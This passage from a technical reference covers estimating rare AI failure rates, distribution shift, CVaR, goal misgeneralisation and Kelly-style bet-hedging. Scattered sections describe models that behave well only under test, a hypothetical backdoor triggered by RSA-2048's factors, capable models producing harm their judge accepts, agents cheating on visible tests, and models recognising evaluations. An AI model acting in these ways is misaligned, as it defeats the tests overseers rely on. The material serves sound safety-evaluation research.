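The constant guess is used in place of plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Importance sampling was the most accurate method on all three models, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition also beat plain sampling. But the ranking varied between distributions. For example, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was more accurate than the random walk on Spanish words with the four-layer model.

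These errors would probably be larger in practice. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's raw estimates, many of which were zero, with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true rates they knew. A tester estimating an unknown failure rate would have no such tokens to fit it to. The "true" rates are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event.

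The comparison does not show which approach is better for harder problems. None of the targets was as hard to find as a chosen hash, so the searches had a fair chance of success. Quadratic Logit Decomposition also reused the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needed new runs for each one. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods, which Wu and Hilton did not try, might have done better than the ones they used.

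Wu and Hilton remain more interested in methods based on internals because of how these methods could be used in training. A developer can lower an importance-sampling estimate by training on the failures that the sampling finds, which is ordinary adversarial training. If an estimate comes from the internals, the developer could adjust the weights to lower it directly, without an example of the failure.

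### Cumulant propagation

The Alignment Research Center has developed a method that estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested it on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). In these basic networks, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training begins, and the inputs followed a normal distribution.

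The method, cumulant propagation, passes an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution's shape. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure asymmetry. In a normal distribution, all cumulants of third order and above are zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to calculate those of the first layer, and continues through the layers to the mean of the output.

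If a layer's inputs have means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives means $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^\top$. The ReLU step is harder and usually requires an approximation. Suppose a unit's value before ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, its mean is 0.40 and its variance is 0.34. If a unit in the next layer adds two such independent values, the sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. A normal distribution with that mean and variance would be negative 17% of the time, but the actual sum is never negative. Tracking third- and higher-order cumulants reduces this kind of error. The error is also smaller in wide networks, where each unit adds hundreds of values and the sum is closer to normal.

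For a network of width $n$ (the number of units in each layer), Wu and colleagues prove that the method reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Plain sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the method is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small error target, and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. It ignores constant factors, so it does not establish how wide a network must be for the method to be faster in practice.

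In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling at two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower at four, for the same amount of arithmetic. At eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. The method's errors grow as they pass through more layers, whereas sampling error does not depend on depth. The current code also often runs slower than sampling because Wu and colleagues have not optimised it.

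In 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest used deeper networks than those on which cumulant propagation had done best. Networks in the first phase had 32 layers of width 256, and those in the second, which closed on 17 October, had 16 layers of width 1,024 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

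### Rare events in random networks

To test cumulant propagation on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this function's input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 and gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary runs.

Plain sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need more than six million runs to match that accuracy, about 1,100 times the computation. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than the alternatives until the probability fell to about 1 in 57 million. At still lower probabilities, it was not much better than guessing zero.

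The second-best method used ordinary runs to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant just before the final step, then extrapolated from them. The best method's advantage therefore comes partly from calculating these cumulants more accurately than the same amount of sampling can.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to copy a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents this experiment as a first step towards training a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in the training samples.

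### The matching sampling principle

The centre conjectures that a similar method exists for every kind of neural network. According to its matching sampling principle, a "mechanistic" method can estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as accurately and in the same time, if it is also given an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation must be no longer than the network's list of weights, but no human needs to understand it.

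"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic method may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and an initial calculation suggests that it outputs 1 for half of them. A tester then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate that the network outputs 1 for all inputs. A mechanistic method with no further information would count the 100 known results and keep its original estimate of 50% for the other 924, which gives 55% overall. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but the centre is concerned about models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

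The main argument for the conjecture is that any result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. Neyman considers a circuit that should output 1 on 50% of inputs but does so on only 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can include this and the method can correct for it. If only the first ten input bits matter and the 49% is a coincidence of how the circuit treats them, the explanation can include the fact that the other bits are irrelevant, and the method can then check all 1,024 combinations of the first ten. In both cases, the method does at least as well as sampling.

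An explanation could succeed trivially by stating the answer. To rule this out, the full version of the conjecture requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. A more practical version also requires a way to find the explanation, by recording structure as training creates it. Neyman estimates that if this took as much computation as training, the total computation would double.

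The argument makes the conjecture plausible but is far from a proof, because a cause may exist without having a short description that an algorithm can use. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, since it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The centre has methods for several random problems, but random networks have little structure to explain. Michael Winer, a researcher at the centre, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which a method must use an explanation of structure. Winer adds that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

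### Trained networks and real inputs

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are nearly normal, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method would leave these out. In 2025 Neyman reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, though these are still much simpler than modern language models.

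Real inputs pose a separate difficulty because their properties can be correlated. David Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former researcher at the centre, describes a hypothetical model that fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, assuming independence gives a failure rate of 8 in a trillion. But if the three always appear together, the rate is 1 in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so the network's weights may contain no information about it.

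The centre usually replies that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself has learned about such correlations. After a year there, Matolcsi still could not say exactly what this standard means. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. Winer's reason is that training may have shaped the model to look good in tests, while nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. This division is sensible, but Winer says the centre has spent very little time on the problem.

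Even a correct estimate may be of little use for a model that misbehaves only after a particular signal. Matolcsi describes a model that behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Any distribution that a tester can write down today gives those factors an astronomically low probability, so the estimated failure rate would be just as low, and training to reduce it would hardly change the model. Hilton suggests defining a distribution by a condition, such as all inputs whose hash starts with a long run of zeros, even if nobody can produce an example. Such a distribution would include the trigger, but no existing method can estimate a language model's failure rate on such inputs.

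Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could reliably estimate how often a chatbot, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words and end with a particular threat. The chatbot could reach that ending in too many ways, and web searches would make the result depend on what it finds online. The 2026 results, which came after this critique, show that a mechanistic method can beat sampling on rare events. They do not resolve the objection, because they concern a single calculation in a random network.

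### Defining harm as a property of outputs

The property $C$ must also have an exact definition. Wu and Hilton's single tokens meet this requirement, but a developer worried about one token could block it. For more complex failures, Wu and Hilton suggest having a second model judge the output. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains any bugs. The method would then have to analyse both networks, and the result would include the second model's mistakes. Neyman adds that a model more capable than its judge might learn to produce harmful outputs that the judge accepts.

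The judge's false alarms could far outnumber the real failures, as in an ordinary test. Wu and Hilton therefore say that a test for hidden catastrophic behaviour would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

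## When conditions in use differ from those in the test

A failure rate belongs to a policy and a distribution of tasks together. Suppose a policy fails once in a million ordinary cases and once in 100 cases of a rare kind. If the rare kind makes up 1 in 100,000 cases, the overall failure rate is

$$0.99999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.00001 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about 1 in 910,000. If the rare kind grows to 1 in 100 cases, the rate becomes

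$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 10^{-2} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about 1 in 9,900. The rate has risen about ninetyfold, although the policy is the same.

A test before the change would have given little warning. A million cases would include about ten of the rare kind, and the policy would have a 90% chance of handling all ten correctly. By the rule of three, three million cases without a failure would put the overall failure rate below one in a million. But only about 30 of those cases would be of the rare kind, so the failure rate on that kind could still be almost 10%. Once the rare kind made up 1 in 100 cases, the policy would then fail in nearly one case in 1,000.

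Distribution shift is any difference between the test distribution and the deployment distribution. Its effect on AI agents can be large. On Li, Ko and colleagues' office tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of runs in retail and 8% in car insurance. At those rates, it would pass 63% of runs for a company with nine retail tasks for every insurance task, and 14% for a company with the opposite mix.

### Changed mixes, changed outcomes and new inputs

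Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in dry weather and rain, then uses it through a winter with snow. By then the robot's wheels have worn, so it slips more often in the rain.

| Weather | Share of test | Share of use | Failure rate in test | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Rain | 10% | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| Snow | 0% | 20% | unknown | 30% |

The overall failure rate rises from 1.4% to 8.9%. Part of the increase comes from a change in the mix of inputs, because rain is more common. Part comes from a change in outcomes for the same inputs, because the robot now fails more often in the same rain. The rest comes from snow, an input the test did not include.

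Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure these parts separately. Outcomes before and after a shift are comparable only for inputs that occur in both periods, so the method needs a shared distribution $S$ made up of such inputs. Let $P$ be the test distribution and $D$ the deployment distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_D(x)$ be the average losses on input $x$ under each. The change in average loss is then

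$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{changed mix}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_D-R_P]}_{\text{changed outcomes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[R_D]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_D]}_{\text{new or rarely tested inputs}}.$$

For the robot, a natural choice of $S$ is the dry and rainy weather it meets in use, in the ratio 50 to 30. On this mix, the old failure rates give an overall failure rate of 2.5% and the new ones give 3.6%. Of the total increase, 1.1 points therefore come from the changed mix, 1.1 points from the worn wheels and 5.3 points from snow. A different $S$ would divide the increase somewhat differently, though Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice.

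Real inputs rarely come with labels as simple as "rain". The method therefore finds the shared inputs by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, and gives most weight to those the classifier cannot tell apart.

The division matters because each cause has a different remedy. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts whether people have jobs was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, retraining with more weight on those people may help. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the developer needs new data from Maryland or extra information about each person. If Maryland has kinds of people who barely appear in the West Virginia data, a survey of those people would help most.

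### Reweighting test results

A tester who knows how the mix will change can often correct the failure rate without running the policy again. This is importance sampling, with the old test as the proposal. The tester weights each failure by $D(x)/P(x)$, the factor by which its input has become more or less common. For the robot, a failure in the rain counts three times and a failure in dry weather counts 0.56 times. Dry weather and rain together then contribute 2 points to the predicted failure rate.

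The calculation leaves out snow because the test didn't include any. Snow's weight would be 20% divided by zero, and there are no results to weight. The overall rate could be from 2% to 22%, depending on how the robot handles snow. The company can test the robot in snow, plan for the 22%, or keep the robot indoors when it snows, as Waymo restricted its cars on fast roads that might flood.

Reweighting also assumes that the same input leads to the same outcomes in use as in the test. It would therefore miss the extra failures from worn wheels. The company couldn't predict these from the weather forecast and would have to observe some failures in use. A driverless-car company that enters a new city may meet all these changes at once, with more hills, different driving habits and unfamiliar road markings.

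Even for inputs that the test did include, a large weight makes the estimate unreliable. In the opening example, each rare case would count 1,000 times after the shift. In nine out of ten tests of a million cases, no rare case would fail, and the reweighted estimate would stay at around one in a million. Most of the other tests would contain one rare-case failure and give an estimate of about one in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Testing 10,000 cases of the rare kind would take far fewer runs and produce about 100 failures. Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of case also lets others recalculate the overall rate for any mix of those kinds.

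Changing the wording of the instructions can matter as much as changing the task. Vaid's lone agents cheated far more often when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Reweighting results from the original instructions could not have predicted this increase, because none of those runs used the new wording.

### The worst average over a set of distributions

Often nobody knows how the mix will change. Distributionally robust evaluation deals with this by stating a set of possible distributions and reporting the highest expected loss over that set:

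$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_D[L].$$

If no case is more than $1/a$ times as common in use as in the test, the worst possible average in use equals the test's CVaR at the worst fraction $a$.

Policy B from the start of this reference lost 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. With $a = 0.01$, each episode may become up to 100 times as common. The worst distribution raises the probability of the bad episode from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so the average loss becomes 100. This is also B's worst-1% CVaR.

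For a general proof, take any threshold $t$ and any distribution $D$ with $D(x) \le P(x)/a$ for every case. A loss $L$ is never more than $t + \max(L-t,0)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_D[L] \le t + \mathbb{E}_D[\max(L-t,0)] \le t + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(L-t,0)].$$

The second step holds because $\max(L-t,0)$ is never negative and no case is more than $1/a$ times as common under $D$ as under $P$. By the formula given earlier, the lowest value of the right-hand side over all $t$ is the CVaR, so no distribution in the set can have a higher average loss. One distribution reaches this limit by making each case in the worst fraction $a$ exactly $1/a$ times as common and dropping all the others. Its average loss is the average loss over the worst fraction $a$.

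The same result applies to groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up 5% of all cases, serving only that group makes its members 20 times as common. The worst-5% CVaR is therefore at least as high as the average loss in any group that makes up 5% or more of the cases. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes CVaR as an upper bound on the worst group's loss that can be used when the groups are unknown. According to *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), a broad class of other tail measures also corresponds to the worst average loss over a set of distributions.

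The identity gives a second reason to report CVaR. Someone who cares only about averages but is unsure of the future mix of cases may want to know the worst average, and CVaR provides it without further tests. CVaR still depends entirely on cases that occurred in the test.

### Choosing the set

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a method that lets the tester choose which features of a case may become more or less common. If the tester chooses only the weather, the method searches for the worst change in how often each kind of weather occurs. It can make the failures themselves more common if the chosen features include every detail of a case and its outcome.

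This choice has a large effect in the opening example. Suppose frequencies can increase at most a thousandfold. If only the frequencies of the two *kinds* of case can change, the worst failure rate is 1 in 9,900, the same as in the example. If the frequencies of individual outcomes can change, the worst rate is about 1 in 910, 11 times as high.

When every failure is equally bad, CVaR computed over individual outcomes only rescales the failure rate, so it cannot reverse the ranking of two policies. The ranking can change only if the tester groups cases by features that exist before the outcome, such as weather, location or type of customer.

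The tester must also choose $a$. In one example, Li, Namkoong and Xia test models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set $a$ to 5%, the share of the smallest such group. For the worst 5%, the squared prediction error was as much as six times the average. A doctor choosing a model by its average error would not have seen this. However, all four models did about equally badly on their worst 5%, so a more complicated model would not have solved the problem.

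Alternatively, the tester can start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $a$ that keeps the worst average within that limit. For example, if a policy fails once in a million cases and the limit is one failure in 10,000, then $a$ is 1%. The policy stays within the limit as long as no case becomes more than 100 times as common.

A test on satellite images gives some evidence that the method can predict performance in later years. Li, Namkoong and Xia evaluated four models that identify land use, using images from before 2014. All four were about 60% accurate. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest loss in the worst subgroups. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all the models did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%. This is only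 one comparison of four models, and CLIP models already had a reputation for coping well with shifts.

The usual objection is that any stated set of conditions is either too small or too pessimistic. For the delivery robot, a set containing every possible mix of dry weather and rain gives a worst failure rate of 5% in the test data, but the actual rate in winter was 8.9%. A set that also allows snow every day gives 30%, which is far too high for a city with five snowy days a year. Dai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between false reassurance and over-conservatism.

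They suggest choosing plausible types of shift first, then setting their size from past periods of stress. For the robot, the company could look up the snowiest month in the last 20 years. They also recommend reporting the ordinary and worst-case results together, so that readers can see how much the choice of set matters, and switching to a more cautious mode when real conditions go beyond the set. The advice is sensible, although they do not test it. It lets readers challenge the choice of set, which is an improvement on reporting a single failure rate without stating that it assumes no shift.

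Past records don't contain inputs that have never occurred, but adding random noise to known inputs can produce some of them. The Alignment Research Center points out that with enough noise, every possible input has some probability of appearing, including any that would cause a catastrophe. But most of these inputs would be unrealistic, and the catastrophic ones might have little in common with those that occur in practice. The Center thinks that reducing failures on such inputs may still make a model somewhat safer in use.

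### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Two policies with the same test score can respond very differently to a shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They kept the data and the type of model fixed and varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. The resulting models scored similarly on the ordinary test but differently on stress tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

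The more familiar explanation for failures under shift is that the training data contain a misleading clue. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that scored as well as possible on those data would use the ink, so every such model would do badly on patients without it. With underspecification, a model could score just as well without misleading clues, but training may or may not produce that model. A stress test of one trained model is therefore weak evidence about another, even if only the seed differs, so a developer who retrains a policy needs to repeat the test.

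Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure in which a policy remains competent after a shift but acts as though it had a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must avoid enemies and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so no amount of extra testing on similar levels could have shown which goal the agent had learned.

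Even a test with the coin in new places can make an agent look partly successful when there is no baseline for comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of such levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and describes it running straight past coins.

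Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, it kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training. There seems to be no general rule for how much variety is enough, and the developer has to know which feature to vary.

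### Whether test accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that a model's accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data well, although underspecification suggests that it would predict little. The study trained more than 3,000 models and compared the two accuracies for each. When both were rescaled with the normal distribution and plotted against each other, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 models tested on a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 98.4% for models tested on satellite images from later years.

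Models usually did worse on the shifted data than their test accuracy suggested. But the models that did best on the ordinary test also tended to do best after the shift. If this were always true, developers could choose a model by its ordinary test score and worry only about how far the score would fall.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On images of breast tissue, models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals stained and scanned their samples differently. D'Amour and colleagues had warned about this kind of spread.

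*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship between accuracy before and after a shift can reverse. In one experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, the two rose together when few training labels were wrong. When many were wrong, models with higher accuracy before the shift had lower accuracy after it. The reversal depended on models fitting the wrong labels exactly, and it disappeared when training stopped earlier.

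Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that models' accuracy before and after a shift can correlate well overall but poorly in large parts of the data. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted data for examples on which models that were more accurate before the shift did worse. For wildlife photographs from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total. Many photographs in the subset showed partly hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, whereas the rest looked more like the daylight scenes in the training data.

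The largest subset came from chest X-rays. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital system but −0.60 over 55,000 (77%) of them. Both can be true because average accuracy depends on the size of the changes as well as how many X-rays they affect. If a new model loses one point of accuracy on 77% of X-rays and gains ten points on the other 23%, its average accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

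A search over so many examples could produce a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlation in another. It remained negative even when the two groups had different types of network. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the difficulty of the images alone doesn't explain the effect.

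These checks are good evidence that the subsets are real, but a hospital would struggle to use them. The search needs correct labels for the shifted data, which a developer does not have before release. The subsets are also hard to describe. In the chest X-rays, one group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full data, a difference too small to identify the affected patients. When the researchers asked other AI models to describe the subsets of photographs, the descriptions were inconsistent. Their claim also became more cautious between the preprint, which says that the positive correlation is often an artefact of combining different examples, and the conference abstract by Salaudeen and colleagues, which says that it can be.

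Models that learn from images and text together did not show the reversal. Their accuracy on the subsets correlated with their accuracy on the original data at 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither. In either case, the experiment did not test the same shift.

Test accuracy is a reasonable first guide to which model will do better after a mild shift, but a poor guide for any particular group of cases. Likewise, among agents on the 2026 office tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.4 overall but not on travel bookings. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the correct answers, can also be a poor guide. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), it closely tracked performance on familiar data, but on shifted data the most accurate version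 of the model had some of the worst perplexity because it was very confident in its remaining mistakes.

None of this shows how a shift affects the rate of rare failures. Two models could have the same accuracy before and after the shift, yet one could make severe mistakes a thousand times as often as the other. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy under shift from a model's output scores, with an error below 10% on every dataset tested. That is useful for deciding whether a classifier still works, but far too rough for estimating a failure rate of one in a million. According to the paper, no such method can be right under all conditions.

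### Models that recognise tests

A test can itself cause a shift if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. Models may notice less when they aren't asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it studied also carry information about whether a prompt comes from a test. It is less clear how much models act on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they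 otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the test environment. If a model becomes suspicious because a task is unusual, the same task should make it equally suspicious in real use, so the test may still be representative. An obviously fake file system is a more serious problem, because reweighting cannot correct for a clue that appears in every test case and never in real use.

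## Adaptation as a bet in gambling and evolutionary biology

The wealth of a gambler who reinvests all winnings is multiplied by some factor each round, as is the size of a plant population that regrows each year from its surviving seeds. A single factor of zero wipes out all earlier gains, so a strategy with a high average return can still end in ruin. The best strategy depends on how often good and bad rounds will come, but both the gambler and the plant have to commit to one before this is known.

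### Why the average logarithm decides long-run growth

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before anyone else hears them. The teams are equally strong, so every bet pays even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything on each game and will double the money every time.

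Now suppose noise on the wire makes it right only 60% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per game and reaches 6.2 times the original stake after ten games. But this average comes from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the stake and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

If the gambler instead bets a fraction $f$ of the money each time, $w$ wins and $l$ losses multiply it by $(1+f)^w(1-f)^l$. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Over many games, the average logarithm per game settles at

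$$G(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f).$$

This is the long-run growth rate. It is highest at $f = 0.2$, where the money grows by about 2% per game. At $f = 0.4$ it is slightly negative, so the gambler slowly loses money even though each bet has a positive expected profit.

The logarithm matters because reinvested winnings multiply, not because of how much the gambler values money. Kelly notes that a gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, and cannot reinvest, should maximize average winnings, because those winnings add rather than multiply.

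Population geneticists found a similar rule. *Evolution in a variable environment* (Frank and Slatkin, 1990) describes a 1955 model by Dempster in which reproductive success varies over time and selection favours the genotype whose success has the highest geometric mean. The geometric mean is the exponential of the average logarithm, so ranking strategies by either gives the same order.

### How many seeds should germinate

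Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. In a simplified version, each germinating seed leaves four seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while dormant seeds always survive. If a share $g$ germinates, the population multiplies by $4g + (1-g) = 1+3g$ in a good year and by $1-g$ in a bad one. With 80% good years, the long-run growth rate is

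$$0.8\ln(1+3g) + 0.2\ln(1-g).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g = 11/15$, or about 0.73. The population then grows 1.95-fold a year in the long run.

| Share germinating | Average yearly factor, 80% good years | Long-run yearly factor, 80% good years | Long-run yearly factor, 50% good years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.15 |
| 0.73 | 2.61 | 1.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 2.98 | 1.80 | 0.61 |
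| 1 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 |

The average is highest when every seed germinates, but then the first bad year wipes out the population. In nature, a plant whose seeds never germinate also dies out, because buried seeds eventually die (Rees, 1994). Cohen's full model includes these deaths.

Keeping some seeds dormant is an example of bet-hedging, which Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic variability*, define as giving up some arithmetic mean success for a higher geometric mean. Bet-hedging helps only when bad conditions affect many individuals at once. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, contrast drought, which affects a whole population together, with predation, which mostly affects individuals separately. If mice ate a random fifth of the seedlings every year and there were no droughts, a large population would multiply by about 3.2 every year, and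 dormancy would only slow its growth.

### The cost of wrong odds

If the share of good years falls from 80% to 50%, a population that still germinates 73% of its seeds shrinks by about 8% a year in the long run. If it germinated one third of them, it would grow by about 15% a year. The long-run log growth rates are −0.079 and 0.144, so keeping the outdated strategy lowers the growth rate by 0.223.

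This loss is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a set of assumed probabilities $q_i$ is from the true probabilities $p_i$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two sets are the same and positive otherwise. Here the true odds are 50:50 and the strategy suits odds of 80:20, so

$$D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.223.$$

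To see why the two numbers agree, let $q$ be the share of good years the plant is adapted to. If $q$ is at least one quarter, the best share of seeds to germinate is $g = (4q-1)/3$. The population then multiplies by $4q$ in a good year and by $\tfrac43(1-q)$ in a bad one. Each factor is a constant times the probability of that kind of year under the odds the plant is adapted to. When we subtract this plant's growth rate from that of a plant adapted to the true odds, the constants cancel and only the logarithms of the probability ratios remain.

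The same rule holds for a horse race with any number of horses, if the gambler bets all the money each time and divides it among them. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, write the growth rate as

$$\sum_i p_i\ln o_i - H(p) - D(p\,\|\,f),$$

where $o_i$ is the payout on horse $i$, $f_i$ is the share of money on it, and $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the race is. The gambler controls only the last term, and makes it zero by betting on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning. If the track takes no cut, the gambler can therefore ignore the posted payouts.

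Misjudging the probability of a rare event can be especially harmful. A plant adapted to 99% good years germinates 98.7% of its seeds. If only 80% of years are good, it grows 1.27-fold a year in the long run, compared with 1.95-fold for a plant adapted to those conditions. As the assumed probability of a bad year approaches zero, the loss in logarithmic growth rate increases without limit.

Fleig and Balasubramanian (2023), in *Playing it safe*, study this problem for bettors who have to learn the odds from limited data. If 80% of years are good, there is an 11% chance that ten years in a row are all good. A rule based on this record alone would germinate every seed. Fleig and Balasubramanian recommend making the estimate simpler and less extreme. For example, adding one imaginary good year and one imaginary bad year gives an estimate of 11 good years in 12. The plant would then germinate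 89% of its seeds, and its population would still grow 1.82-fold a year under the true odds. This kind of bias also increased growth in their model of bacteria that switch randomly between two states.

### What a cue is worth

A plant can do better if its seeds respond to a signal that predicts the coming season, such as early rain. Cohen (1967), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*, extended the seed model to include such signals. The best fraction of seeds to germinate depends on the signal, and long-run growth is higher when signals correlate more strongly with later yields.

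Suppose half of all years are good and a cue predicts the type of year correctly 75% of the time. The best share of seeds to germinate is two thirds after a promising cue and zero after a discouraging one. Using the cue raises long-run growth from 1.15-fold to 1.32-fold a year, a gain of 0.131 on the natural log scale.

That gain equals the mutual information between the cue and the year, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty on average:

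$$I = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\ln\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}.$$

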